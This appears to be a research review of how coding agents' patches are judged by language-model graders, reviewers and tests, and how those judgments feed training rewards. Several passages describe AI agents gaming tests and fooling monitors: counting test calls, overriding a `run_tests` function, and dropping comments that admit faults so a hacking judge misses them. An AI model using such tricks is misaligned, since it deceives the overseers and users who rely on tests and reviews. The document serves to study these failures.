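The rate at which two judges disagree sets a lower limit on their average error rate. If they answer a yes-or-no question differently, exactly one of them is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 6.4% means that their error rates average at least 3.2%. The disagreement rate doesn't set an upper limit, because judges who agree may both be wrong.

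Two judges may also agree because they have read the same evidence. Both judges in this study saw the scores on the hidden data, which are good evidence of cheating and would have moved both towards the right answer. Two reviewers who read "all tests pass" in the same description may agree just as often, and both be wrong. GLM-5.2, a third judge from a different developer, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of the runs, but it had read the same evidence too, so its agreement doesn't rule out this explanation.

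### Same code, different text

None of these tests compared a judge's verdicts on the same code with and without the text, which would isolate the text's effect.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this experiment on solutions that people had submitted to programming contests. They used five programming languages, with 200 problems in each and one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, and removed all the original comments. They then made a superficial change to each solution and asked language models again whether it was correct. The most effective way to win approval was a single comment declaring that the code was correct. These are the results for Python:

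| Judge | Wrong code approved | With the comment | Correct code approved | With the comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 49% | 85% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 48% | 80% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 35% | 64% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 42% | 49% | 83% |

The comment made every judge approve more code, both correct and incorrect. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the share of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's approvals that were wrong rose from 23% to 30%. A test that used only correct solutions would have made the judges look more accurate with the comment than without it.

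Comments that presented the author as an expert made little difference, while comments that presented the author as a beginner made most judges stricter. Comments that described the wrong task had the largest effect on several judges. With these comments, GPT-4o's approval rate for correct Java code fell from 87% to 60%, so an agent that carelessly misdescribes correct code can have it rejected.

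Some changes raised approval without making any claim about the code. When the researchers added eight unused functions to each Python solution, Gemini 2.0 Flash approved 53% of the wrong solutions, up from 37%. Replacing the variable names with long strings of random letters also tended to raise approval, although it would have made the code harder for a person to follow.

Moon and colleagues had the judge write test cases before giving its verdict. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, this reduced the comment's effect on wrong code from about 12 percentage points to 7, but it also reduced the judge's accuracy on unaltered code from 72% to 67%.

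The judges in that study are old, and a current model would recognise many of these contest bugs immediately, but studies from 2026 still find that presentation affects the verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had judges pick the better of two pieces of code, with a note in the judge's instructions that favoured one of them. The notes used twelve kinds of cue, including a confident tone, a claim that one candidate was a refined version, and visible step-by-step reasoning. Two of the three judges were small open models, and the third was a commercial GPT model. The GPT model's accuracy changed most, falling from 77% to 63%, when it had to choose between two sets of unit tests and the note mentioned something irrelevant, such as attractive formatting.

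Cues of this kind mislead a judge when they favour the worse candidate, so a benchmark that always places them on the better one would make the judge look more accurate than it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's sensitivity to such cues alongside its accuracy.

In the experiment most relevant to code review, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (*Words Speak Louder Than Code*, 2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code in three languages contained a security vulnerability. Each model saw the same code with reassuring context and with alarming context. The context concerned the author (a senior security engineer or a new junior developer), the task (checking that the code meets standards or looking for threats), or the verdict of an earlier analysis (safe or vulnerable). Real review tools supply similar information. PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, two tools the paper names,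 give the model the title and description that the contributor wrote.

Of these kinds of context, an earlier verdict is the most similar to an agent's claim that it has tested its patch. Switching that verdict from safe to vulnerable changed the results by 23.5% on average, compared with 18.4% for changing the author's identity and 33.2% for changing the task wording. These figures compare reassuring context with alarming context, so they don't measure how much a reassuring claim changes the verdict compared with no claim. Some models instead became more suspicious when the author or the earlier verdict was reassuring. The researchers limited the models' explanations to ten words, which may have restricted the models' reasoning.

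The context changed how readily the models flagged code but did not make them better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Alarming context led them to flag more of both, by nearly equal amounts, just as the comment in the study by Moon and colleagues led judges to approve more of both. Models that changed their verdict to "vulnerable" often failed to identify the actual vulnerability.

This limits how much a team can gain by telling its reviewer to be strict. The team controls the task wording, which had the largest effect of the three, so it can easily make its reviewer reject more patches, but many of the extra patches rejected will be good. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise found that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more, and that a reviewer can reject a lot of correct code and still accept buggy code.

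Context also mattered more for vulnerabilities that a model can find only by working out what the code means. These were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to it as vulnerabilities with a recognisable pattern. The date parser that guesses the day and month is a fault of this harder kind, since no single line of it looks wrong. If ordinary bugs behave like vulnerabilities, a confident description would do the most damage when a reviewer has to work out what the code means to find the bug.

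An agent's visible reasoning can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, found that altering the reasoning text made judges wrongly approve work more often, and that a judge's accuracy before the alterations did not predict how robust it would be to them.

### Noticing that a description is false

A reviewer could guard against misleading descriptions by comparing them with the code. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models do this with commit messages, the short notes that developers store with each change. The researchers took real messages from 50 open-source projects and had Claude Sonnet 4 falsify them. Each false message named the wrong file or component, described an addition as a removal, misstated the change's purpose, left out an important part, or mentioned a change that never happened.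 Six open-weight models then judged whether each message matched its code change.

The paper reports that the models caught 86% of the false messages on average and accepted 64% of the accurate ones. These two figures are probably swapped. The final dataset contains 19,967 false messages and 32,160 accurate ones. The paper also gives each model's precision, which should be the share of flagged messages that were false. The published precision figures are consistent with the other rates only if the accurate messages, the larger group, are counted as the ones to flag. For Kimi-K2, the published rates of 82.7% and 85.1% give a precision of about 78% with the groups as described, and 89.9%, the published figure, with the groups swapped. The other models' figures fit the same pattern.

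If the labels are indeed swapped, the models caught 64% of the false messages on average and accepted 86% of the accurate ones. Their catch rates would range from 22% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that accepted almost everything, to 85% for Kimi-K2. A swap also fits the paper's counts of shared errors, which include 1,272 false messages that all six models missed but only 235 accurate ones that all six rejected.

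Either way, the test was easier than real review. The prompt asked directly whether the message matched the change, while a reviewer usually has to judge the whole patch. The researchers also filtered the falsified messages with Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote its own summary of each change. They kept a falsified message only if Claude found that it differed from the summary and that the original message matched. This removed about 60% of the falsified messages. Many of those were not really false, but the filter would also have removed false messages too subtle for Claude to notice. The messages were also short, averaging 85 characters, whereas a pull request description can run to several paragraphs.

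The models had more trouble catching false statements about a change's purpose than wrong file names, components or operations. This matters because an agent's description of its change is largely about purpose. For example, to check the claim that the hard-coded date parser supports day-first dates, a reviewer has to work out what the code does with dates other than the two in the tests.

### Work that was not written for the reviewer

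In all of these studies, the agents and people whose work was judged had no reason to tailor it to the judge. The agents in EvilGenie and ImpossibleBench were trying to pass tests, those in BaitBench were trying to raise a score, and the people who wrote the contest solutions did not know about GPT-4o.

As a result, some of the bad work is unusually easy to recognise. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted how many times the test had called it, so that it could return a different answer the second time. It put the name of the test in a comment next to the counter. In another, GPT-5 created an error code that would compare as equal to any piece of text, and wrote in a comment that this was to satisfy the tests. A judge that catches these may be relying on the comments, which an agent could delete without changing how the code works.

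In BaitBench, both judges classified 681 runs as reward hacking. Prasad and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote in those runs. It found at least some awareness of the problem in 92% of them, though sometimes only a general worry about overfitting. In 17%, the agent openly questioned whether its method was valid. The judges had access to the record of the agent's work, so these admissions may have made the reward hacking easier for them to identify.

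What agents write can also change while their behaviour stays the same. The researchers repeated each run with an instruction not to rely on shortcuts. In the 238 pairs of runs where the agent hacked both times and there was enough text to compare, agents presented the shortcut as a success in 56% of runs without the instruction and 37% with it. They openly questioned the shortcut in 10% of runs without the instruction and 26% with it. A reward for winning approval could just as easily make agents less candid about their hacks.

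The experiments with altered text are limited in a different way, because a fixed set can't show whether they understate or exaggerate the danger. Researchers chose the comments and notes in advance and applied them to every piece of code without tailoring them to a particular judge, so the 12-point increase in GPT-4o's false approvals came from one untuned attempt. Training against the same judge could produce more effective text, but agents might also rarely write anything like the researchers' comments.

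A team can use a fixed set to rule out a reviewer that already approves too much bad work. A good result is harder to interpret, because it applies only to the mix of bad work in that set. If an agent's reward depended on the reviewer, the openly labelled shortcuts would probably be among the first kinds of bad work to disappear.

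## Choosing among candidate patches with graders and tests

An agent that fails to fix an issue on one attempt may fix it on another, so developers can run it many times and have a checker (tests, a grader, or both) choose which patch to submit. A grader's mistakes can then lead to the wrong patch being submitted, whereas on a fixed set of old work they only lower its measured accuracy.

In the April 2025 experiment by Jain and colleagues, an agent built on an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt. When the agent made 26 attempts at each issue, it solved 43.7% if tests alone were used to choose the patch, 42.8% with a grader alone, and 51% with both. A perfect checker would have reached 64.4%, the share of issues on which at least one attempt succeeded. An issue counted as solved if the patch passed the benchmark's hidden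 tests, which have the faults described earlier.

The checkers had no access to those hidden tests. Used separately, the newly written tests and the grader both soon stopped improving with extra attempts. Together they solved 255 issues, a little over halfway between the number solved with a single attempt and the number that perfect selection would solve. On another 67 issues, the agent had written a correct patch but the combined checker chose a wrong one.

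These scores all date from April 2025, and the benchmark has since lost most of its value as a measure of coding ability. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting results after finding that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. In June, the evaluation service Vals measured Claude Fable 5 at 95%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. At that score, the model failed 25 tasks. OpenAI's audit had found material flaws in about 82, so the model must have passed at least 57 that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass. OpenAI did not publish its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recompute scores on only the tasks without flaws (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Comparisons between checkers that chose from the same attempts remain more useful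 than the scores themselves, because any memorised fix was available to every checker.

### How each checker scores a patch

The grader in this study was a 14-billion-parameter language model. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,700 attempts, half of them correct, to read an issue, the agent's trajectory and the final patch, and then answer YES or NO. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the score uses two of these:

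score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.54 and NO a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.18), or 0.75. The calculation ignores the remaining 0.28, which belongs to other words. Such scores can rank patches that would all have received a plain YES.

The researchers trained a second agent to explore the repository and write a script of about ten tests for each issue. They first ran the project's own regression tests and gave zero to any patch that did worse on them than the best patch in the pool. Every other patch scored one point for each new test it passed.

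Many patches get the same score. According to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), earlier systems broke these ties by picking one of the tied patches at random or by taking a majority vote.

Ties are common because most of the new tests can't separate good patches from bad ones. Jain and colleagues count a test as distinguishing if some correct patch passes it and no wrong patch does, or the reverse. On most of the issues they examined, fewer than 20% of the tests met this standard. The standard is strict when there are many candidate patches, because one wrong patch that passes disqualifies a test even if all the other wrong patches fail it. But many of the tests had simpler faults. Some passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed on the correct fix because of errors in the test. In one script for Django, most of the test cases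 crashed.

Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if a wrong patch passes it and no correct patch does. Suppose the testing agent misreads 03/04/2026 as 4 March and writes a test that expects that date. The date parser that guesses between day and month will pass, and a correct day-first parser will fail. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests on some issues.

### Whether the agent's reasoning is evidence

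To find out what the grader relied on, Jain and colleagues trained new graders with parts of the input removed. A grader that read only the final patch chose correctly on 37.6% of the issues, 26 issues fewer than the grader that also read the trajectory. A third grader reached 41.4%, but its short label doesn't make clear what it read. The researchers conclude that the agent's written reasoning plays a considerable role, which suggests that this grader read the reasoning without the rest of the trajectory. The label could also mean that it read the trajectory without the reasoning. The reasoning would then add only 1.4 points, and most of the benefit would come from the commands and their output.

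The researchers also looked at one wrong attempt that the grader approved, for an issue with a SymPy function that checks mappings between mathematical groups. A language model's attention weights show roughly which parts of its input contribute most to the next word, so they moved a window along the trajectory and measured the average attention inside it as the grader produced its YES. The two windows with the highest average attention contained the agent's closing list of accomplishments and a passage that announced success and explained the fix, but neither contained the patch.

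The appendix gives the top four windows. One of the other two is the output of a script the agent ran, which reported that the code now worked for two example groups. This is better evidence than a bare claim of success because the code did run, but the agent chose the examples and wrote the success messages. Attention is also only a rough guide to what caused an answer, so deleting the closing list and rescoring the attempt would have been a more direct test.

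Jain and colleagues regard a grader's reliance on the agent's reasoning as a bias, because the grader can take the agent's tone as a sign of success without assessing the patch. But their results show that the trajectory also contains useful information, since the grader that read it chose correctly on 26 more issues than the one that did not.

The trajectory can help a grader because it shows whether the agent reproduced the bug before changing anything, and what happened when it ran the code afterwards. It also includes the contents of files the agent opened. *Dockerless* (2026) observes that trained graders of this sort use no tools and never inspect the repository while scoring. The trajectory is therefore their only view of the code around the changed lines. Some later checkers inspect the repository themselves, or use a rubric that an agent wrote after inspecting it, as in *Agentic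 Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026).

The agent's confidence is evidence that its patch works as long as that confidence rises and falls with its success. Here the two may have been only loosely related. The agent had learned by imitating 3,321 successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it could have learned to claim success at the end whether or not its fix worked. However, it had never been rewarded for winning this grader's approval, and such a reward could have weakened the link further.

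The experiment can't show how much of the grader's reliance on its inputs was justified. Each version was a newly trained grader, so the results measure how much useful information an input contains. The full grader may have used that information badly. A better test would keep a patch fixed and pair it with the reasoning from a different attempt, much as Moon and colleagues kept programs fixed and changed the comments.

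### A shortlist, then the tests

The combined checker first ranks all the patches by the grader's score and keeps the top *n*. For each patch on this shortlist, it adds the two scores:

combined score = number of new tests passed + grader's score

A patch outside the shortlist gets a score of minus infinity, so it can't be chosen. Since the grader's score lies between 0 and 1, one more passed test normally outweighs any difference in grader scores. The grader therefore affects the choice by selecting the shortlist and breaking ties.

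Three hypothetical patches for the day-first date issue all pass the regression tests, but the shortlist has room for only two. The first patch is a correct parser with brief notes from the agent. The second handles only the two dates in the project's tests. The third changes only an error message, but the agent's summary confidently describes a complete fix.

| Patch | Grader's score | New tests passed | Sum | Shortlisted? |
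|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parser | 0.60 | 10 | 10.60 | No |
| Two special cases | 0.70 | 4 | 4.70 | Yes |
| New error message, confident summary | 0.90 | 2 | 2.90 | Yes |

The checker submits the patch with the special cases. The correct parser passes every test, but its test results don't count because it isn't shortlisted. The overrated patch causes this mistake by taking the correct parser's place on the shortlist, though it doesn't win either. If the overrated patch's summary had earned it a score of 0.50, the correct parser would have been shortlisted and would have won with 10.60.

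A longer shortlist makes this less likely, but it also leaves more patches that toxic tests could promote. In the experiment, the shortlist raised the result from 49.8% to 51.0%, which Jain and colleagues attribute to protection from toxic tests. The difference is only six issues, so it could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement came from breaking ties. Choosing patches by tests alone solved 43.7% of the issues, and adding the grader's score without any shortlist raised this to 49.8%. A persuasive summary matters most in these ties. If none of the new tests used a date that the guessing parser gets wrong, that parser and the correct one would both pass all ten, and the grader would choose the better-presented patch.

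The quality of the tests also mattered. The combination solved 47.4% with regression tests only, 48.8% with new tests added from an earlier system that wrote them without exploring the repository, and 51.0% with tests from the trained agent. Going from 16 to 21 coding attempts raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3% and usually took much less computation. The gain from combining the two checkers is consistent with many of their errors being independent. Later work has kept the arrangement, and *LatentSift* (2026) tries to reduce the computation such a sequence of checks requires.

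### Two graders that choose equally well

A grader that chooses well among patches may still be a poor source of reward for training. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, compared two early graders that each chose among 32 attempts per issue. Grader A raised the share of solved issues by 4.7 percentage points over a single attempt, and grader B by 4.5. When the researchers used each grader to reward a coding model in training, the model improved steadily with A, but training with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

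Choosing a winner depends only on which attempt gets the top score, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. An invented case with four attempts at one issue makes the difference clear:

| Attempt | Correct? | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both graders choose attempt 1, so they would do equally well on a test that checks only which attempt they choose. But if their scores were used as rewards, the second grader would reward two wrong attempts more than a correct one.

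Shum and colleagues therefore add two other measures. The first is AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random scores have an AUC of 0.5. The table has four pairs of one correct and one wrong attempt. The first grader scores the correct attempt higher in all four pairs, so its AUC is 1. The second does so in only two, so its AUC is 0.5.

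The second measure is calibration, which is how closely a grader's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Shum and colleagues sort the attempts into ten bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share of its attempts that are correct. They then average these gaps, giving more weight to bands that hold more attempts:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of attempts in the band) × |average score − share correct|

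Suppose a grader gives 50 attempts a score of 0.9 and 30 of them are correct, then gives another 50 a score of 0.2 and 10 of them are correct. The first score is 0.3 higher than the actual success rate of 0.6, and the second matches the actual rate. Each group contains half the attempts, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

Grader A's AUC was 0.095 higher than grader B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. B often gave correct attempts low scores and wrong attempts high ones. Both were trained on 20,000 examples. A's examples came from several models and sources, with two correct attempts for every wrong one. B's came from one model and one source, with four wrong attempts for every correct one.

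This is good evidence that a grader can choose well among candidate patches without providing a usable training reward. It doesn't show which of the two added measures, AUC or calibration, matters, because grader A was better on both. The main training experiment by Shum and colleagues has the same problem, because the third grader they used as a bad example had both a lower AUC and poorer calibration.

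A perfectly calibrated grader can still be useless for training. Their argument that training on such a grader's scores points the model in the same direction, on average, as training on the truth misses this. If 40% of attempts are correct and a grader gives every attempt 0.4, it is perfectly calibrated, but a model can learn nothing from its scores. Calibration can also hide a weakness that a model could exploit. Suppose 70% of the attempts that score 0.7 are correct, but this combines 50% of the ones with long reports and 90% of the ones without. The grader is calibrated at that score but overrates long reports, so a model could learn to write them.

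Some calibration errors don't harm training, but errors that vary from one attempt to another can. Shum and colleagues' training method subtracts the average reward for an issue from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the spread. If the grader is the only source of reward, halving all its scores therefore worsens its calibration but doesn't change any update to the model.

The researchers calculated AUC over all attempts at all 500 issues together, so a grader could get a high AUC just by recognising easy issues and giving every attempt at them a high score. Such a grader would be useless for choosing between attempts at the same issue, or for training that compares such attempts.

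Something like this may have happened with an older grader from the SWE-Gym project. On attempts by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Flash, its AUC was 0.776, nearly the same as the 0.783 of SWE-RM, the researchers' final grader. But SWE-RM's choices raised the share of solved issues from 51.6% with a single attempt to 62.0%, while the older grader's choices lowered it slightly, to 51.2%. Another likely cause is the older grader's limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a limit of that size, even Shum and colleagues' own grader could score only 12.5% of the attempts in one test, and its choices solved 67.4% of the issues. With a 256,000-token limit, it could score all the attempts, and its choices solved 74.4%.

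Checkers built for weaker agents did even worse with a stronger one. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% of the issues in a single attempt. Using the SWE-Gym grader to choose among 32 attempts lowered the result to 65.4%, and using an older set of generated tests lowered it to 65.0%. Using SWE-RM instead raised it from 67.0% to 74.6%, the best result for an open-source model in December 2025.

A larger pool of attempts can also make a weak grader's choices worse. Shum and colleagues found that this could happen with graders trained on fewer than 5,000 examples. Results improved with more training examples up to about 25,000 and only slightly after that, but calibration kept improving. The grader trained on 100,000 examples had about a seventh of the calibration error of one trained on 500.

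Choosing and calibration also came apart when the researchers changed the mixture of correct and wrong attempts in the training data:

| Correct to wrong attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Issues solved by choosing from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

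In the table, which covers attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the calibration error varies more than fourfold, while the share of issues solved stays within 2.4 points. A survey, *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), suggests that choosing by score needs a grader calibrated on an absolute scale, and that comparing patches in pairs avoids this need but takes more calls to the grader. The results in the table suggest that scoring can tolerate a good deal of miscalibration when the scores are used only to choose one patch.

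The mixture of correct and incorrect attempts in the training data probably affects calibration because the grader's scores come to reflect how often those attempts succeed. Two correct attempts in three is close to Qwen3-Coder-Max's real success rate, and a grader trained mostly on failures will tend to score such an agent too low. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same 2:1 mixture also gave the best calibration for the weaker Qwen3-Coder-Flash, which succeeds about half the time. If it is partly right, a grader's calibration could drift as the agent it grades is trained and succeeds more often.

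### A grader's score as part of the reward

For their main training experiment, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score to the result of the tests:

- If the patch passes the tests, the reward is 1 + the grader's score.
- If the agent finishes but the patch fails the tests, the reward is 0 + the grader's score.
- If the agent does not finish, the reward is −0.5 + the grader's score.

There is no shortlist, so the grader can't remove a patch before the test results are counted. The outcome for the three date patches is different here if they keep their grader scores and the tests are the project's own, which try only the two dates that the second patch handles.

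| Patch | Passes the tests? | Grader's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parser | Yes | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Two special cases | Yes | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| New error message, confident summary | No | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A patch that fails the tests earns at most 1, and a patch that passes earns at least 1. The confident summary therefore can't raise the third patch above either of the others, even with a perfect score from the grader. The grader also can't move a patch that games the tests below one that fails them. If it recognised the special cases and gave that patch 0.05, the patch's total reward would still be 1.05.

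A low score from the grader can still have some effect, because training compares attempts at the same issue. In the table, the average reward is 1.40 and the special cases are 0.30 above it, so training makes such patches more likely. If the grader gave the special cases 0.05 instead, the average would be 1.18 and they would be 0.13 below it, so training would make them less likely. This works only because the group includes the correct parser, which raises the average. If every other attempt fails the tests, the special cases have the highest reward no matter how low the grader scores them.

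Persuasive text has the most effect when no attempt passes, because the rewards then differ only in the grader's scores and in whether the agent finished. Dividing the rewards by their spread magnifies small differences, so scores of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 produce the same updates as 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. A failed patch with a slightly more convincing summary could be reinforced as strongly as a real success on another issue. The same happens when every attempt passes. Shum and colleagues ran 16 attempts per issue and removed issues that were too easy or too hard, which would have made both cases less common.

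These situations are also where a grader can help most. With tests alone, 16 failed attempts all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. The model can still learn if a grader scores the attempt that came closest above the others.

The model trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, compared with 51.8% for a model trained on test results alone. It also improved faster and more smoothly. When SWE-RM's score was the whole reward, the model improved quickly at first but ended up weaker, which Shum and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the unverified scores. They don't describe how this model's patches or summaries changed during training, so it may have learned to exploit the grader, or it may only have been learning from noisy scores.

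The three-point advantage amounts to 15 issues, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs. The results on four other coding benchmarks make chance a less likely explanation:

| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
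| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated grader | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

Combining SWE-RM with the tests gave the highest scores on all four benchmarks. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests alone, so its weaker finish made little difference here. The model trained with the poorly calibrated grader scored about half to two-thirds as high as the one trained with tests.

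### Where the grader's standards come from

Shum and colleagues wanted a grader partly because tests are unreliable. Automated pipelines had produced most of the available training tasks, and nobody had checked the quality of their tests. But the researchers took the labels for training the grader from the same kind of tests. They collected more than 400,000 trajectories, about 100,000 of them usable, and labelled each one correct if its patch passed the tests that a fix should turn from failing to passing.

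They acknowledge that some of these labels are wrong. To reduce the errors, they removed issues that no attempt had solved, since over-strict tests or vague descriptions often cause such failures. They expect the grader to learn a sound standard from a large and varied set of examples, despite the remaining errors.

This is reasonable for random errors, but a patch that exploits thin tests always passes, so it is always labeled YES. Removing unsolved issues doesn't remove these patches, because their issues count as solved. The grader might still learn to reject patches with special cases if better tests caught them on other issues. But if thin tests are common enough, it will learn to approve such patches.

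The final results can't show whether the grader learned to recognise correct code or code that passes the tests, because SWE-bench Verified also uses tests to decide which patches are correct. A grader that had learned to choose patches that exploit thin tests would score well for doing so. Jain and colleagues' grader has the same weakness, because its training labels also came from unit tests. Both studies appeared before Yu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests. Running the stronger tests on the patches each grader chose would show which kind of code it had learned to recognise.

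## Training a coding model against a reviewer

Two earlier experiments suggested what could go wrong when a model trains against a fallible judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on programming problems with a reward that stood in for human approval. After training, people judging its programs were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised signs of reward hacking in a model's visible reasoning. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, such a penalty can fail to stop the hacking and can teach the model to disguise its reasoning. In their own study, from November 2026, Wong and colleagues made a language-model judge of finished code part of the reward, repeated the training ten times, and recorded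 how the model's code and explanations changed.

Wen and colleagues trained a coding model using simple tests instead of a human or model reviewer. In a pilot, their evaluators mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's roughly 34 tests. After training, evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, though the programs were barely more likely to be correct. The evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests, yet they accepted wrong programs 18.3 percentage points more often than before. The programs had become harder to read, and some of the wrong ones passed every test the evaluator thought of.

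In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut long inputs short. In a second task, which asked questions about stories, the model usually saw too little of the story to know the answer. When they supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. The code also cut off part of the description in about 30% of the programming problems. They did not rerun the programming experiment, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. In their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in real training.

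### A loophole and a judge that penalises it

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed all the tests. They told the model in the prompt that a function called `run_tests` would evaluate its answer. If the model's code defined its own `run_tests`, that definition replaced the real one, so a wrong answer could earn the full 3.5. They did not tell the model about this loophole or encourage it to cheat. A team could accidentally create the same loophole by loading its tests before running the submitted code.

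At each of 400 training steps, the model attempted 16 problems 16 times each, and the training favoured attempts that scored above the others on the same problem. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier report on the same loophole, used three runs per setting and describes how the hacking began. The untrained model tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of its answers. The model discovered the loophole after 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it was hacking 79% of the evaluation problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem and replaced the tests anyway. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, while others checked a few memorised answers or printed results without comparing them with anything.

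Wong and colleagues used Qwen3-235B, a much larger model from the same family, as the judge. It read the problem and the answer and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the answer looked like reward hacking. An answer that scored above a set threshold lost 3 points, the same number a correct solution earned. They described reward hacking to the judge in general terms, without naming the loophole, and told it not to assume that comments and explanations described the code faithfully. On labelled answers from other runs, the judge caught 67% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the answers that weren't hacks.

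The penalty gave little protection. Hacks still came to outnumber correct answers in most of the ten runs. With the loophole closed, the trained models solved 12.7% of the test problems, slightly more than the untrained model and far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

### How the hacks changed

To find out how the judge failed, the researchers had a language model list recurring features of the answers, merge duplicates, and score samples from the steps just before and after hacking took hold. They compared hacks from runs with and without the judge. The last column below gives the correlation between each feature and the judge's accuracy on hacks in the runs with the judge. A negative number means the judge missed hacks with that feature more often.

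| Feature of the reward hacks | Without the judge | With the judge | Correlation with judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% | −0.03 |
| Test results printed with labels | 5% | 21% | −0.03 |
| Share of the answer that is prose | 10% | 22% | −0.02 |
| Share of the code that is comments | 33% | 26% | −0.12 |
| Answer starts directly with code | 90% | 64% | −0.13 |
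| Prose introduction before the code | 20% | 37% | +0.13 |
| Closing paragraph that expresses doubt | 12% | 3% | +0.14 |
| Comment admitting that the code is broken, unfinished or inefficient | 42% | 6% | +0.17 |

The model had only a weak incentive to add so many more explanations and labelled printouts, although the increase looks like a model learning to persuade its judge, and Wong and colleagues interpret it that way. Since 29% of the hacks had an explanation, the tiny correlation of −0.03 means the judge's accuracy was at most about four percentage points lower on those hacks than on the rest. Avoiding a 3-point penalty four times in a hundred adds about 0.1 to the average reward.

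Other causes could account for some of the growth. A test function that prints its results instead of checking them will pass any answer, so the labelled printouts were often part of the hack. Models trained without the loophole put an explanation after the code in 16% of their answers, so explanations are partly an ordinary habit that models that hacked without a monitor had dropped. Wong and colleagues did not delete the explanation from a hack and rerun the judge, which is how Moon and colleagues isolated the effect of a comment.

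Several features of the model's answers also changed in ways that should have helped the judge. Starting directly with code had the strongest link to missed hacks, but it became less common. Prose introductions, which were linked to better detection, became nearly twice as common. Comments made up a smaller share of the code, although the judge had more trouble catching heavily commented hacks. A model that simply did more of whatever fooled the judge would not have changed in these ways. The correlations as a group are unlikely to be due to chance, which would produce three or four statistically significant results among the 70 features tested, not the 37 found. The significance levels are approximate, though, because answers from the same run aren't independent.

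There is better evidence that the model began leaving out revealing comments. Comments admitting some fault in the code appeared in 42% of hacks without the judge and 6% with it, close to the 7% found among all answers from models that trained without the loophole. These admissions also had the strongest correlation with the judge's accuracy. Because so few of the monitored hacks contained one, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a gap in accuracy of up to 37 percentage points between hacks with and without an admission. Remarks that the test function was optional or only a placeholder also fell, from 37% of hacks to 13%. The model loses nothing by deleting such remarks, and the comments that openly label shortcuts in the fixed test sets could disappear in the same way.

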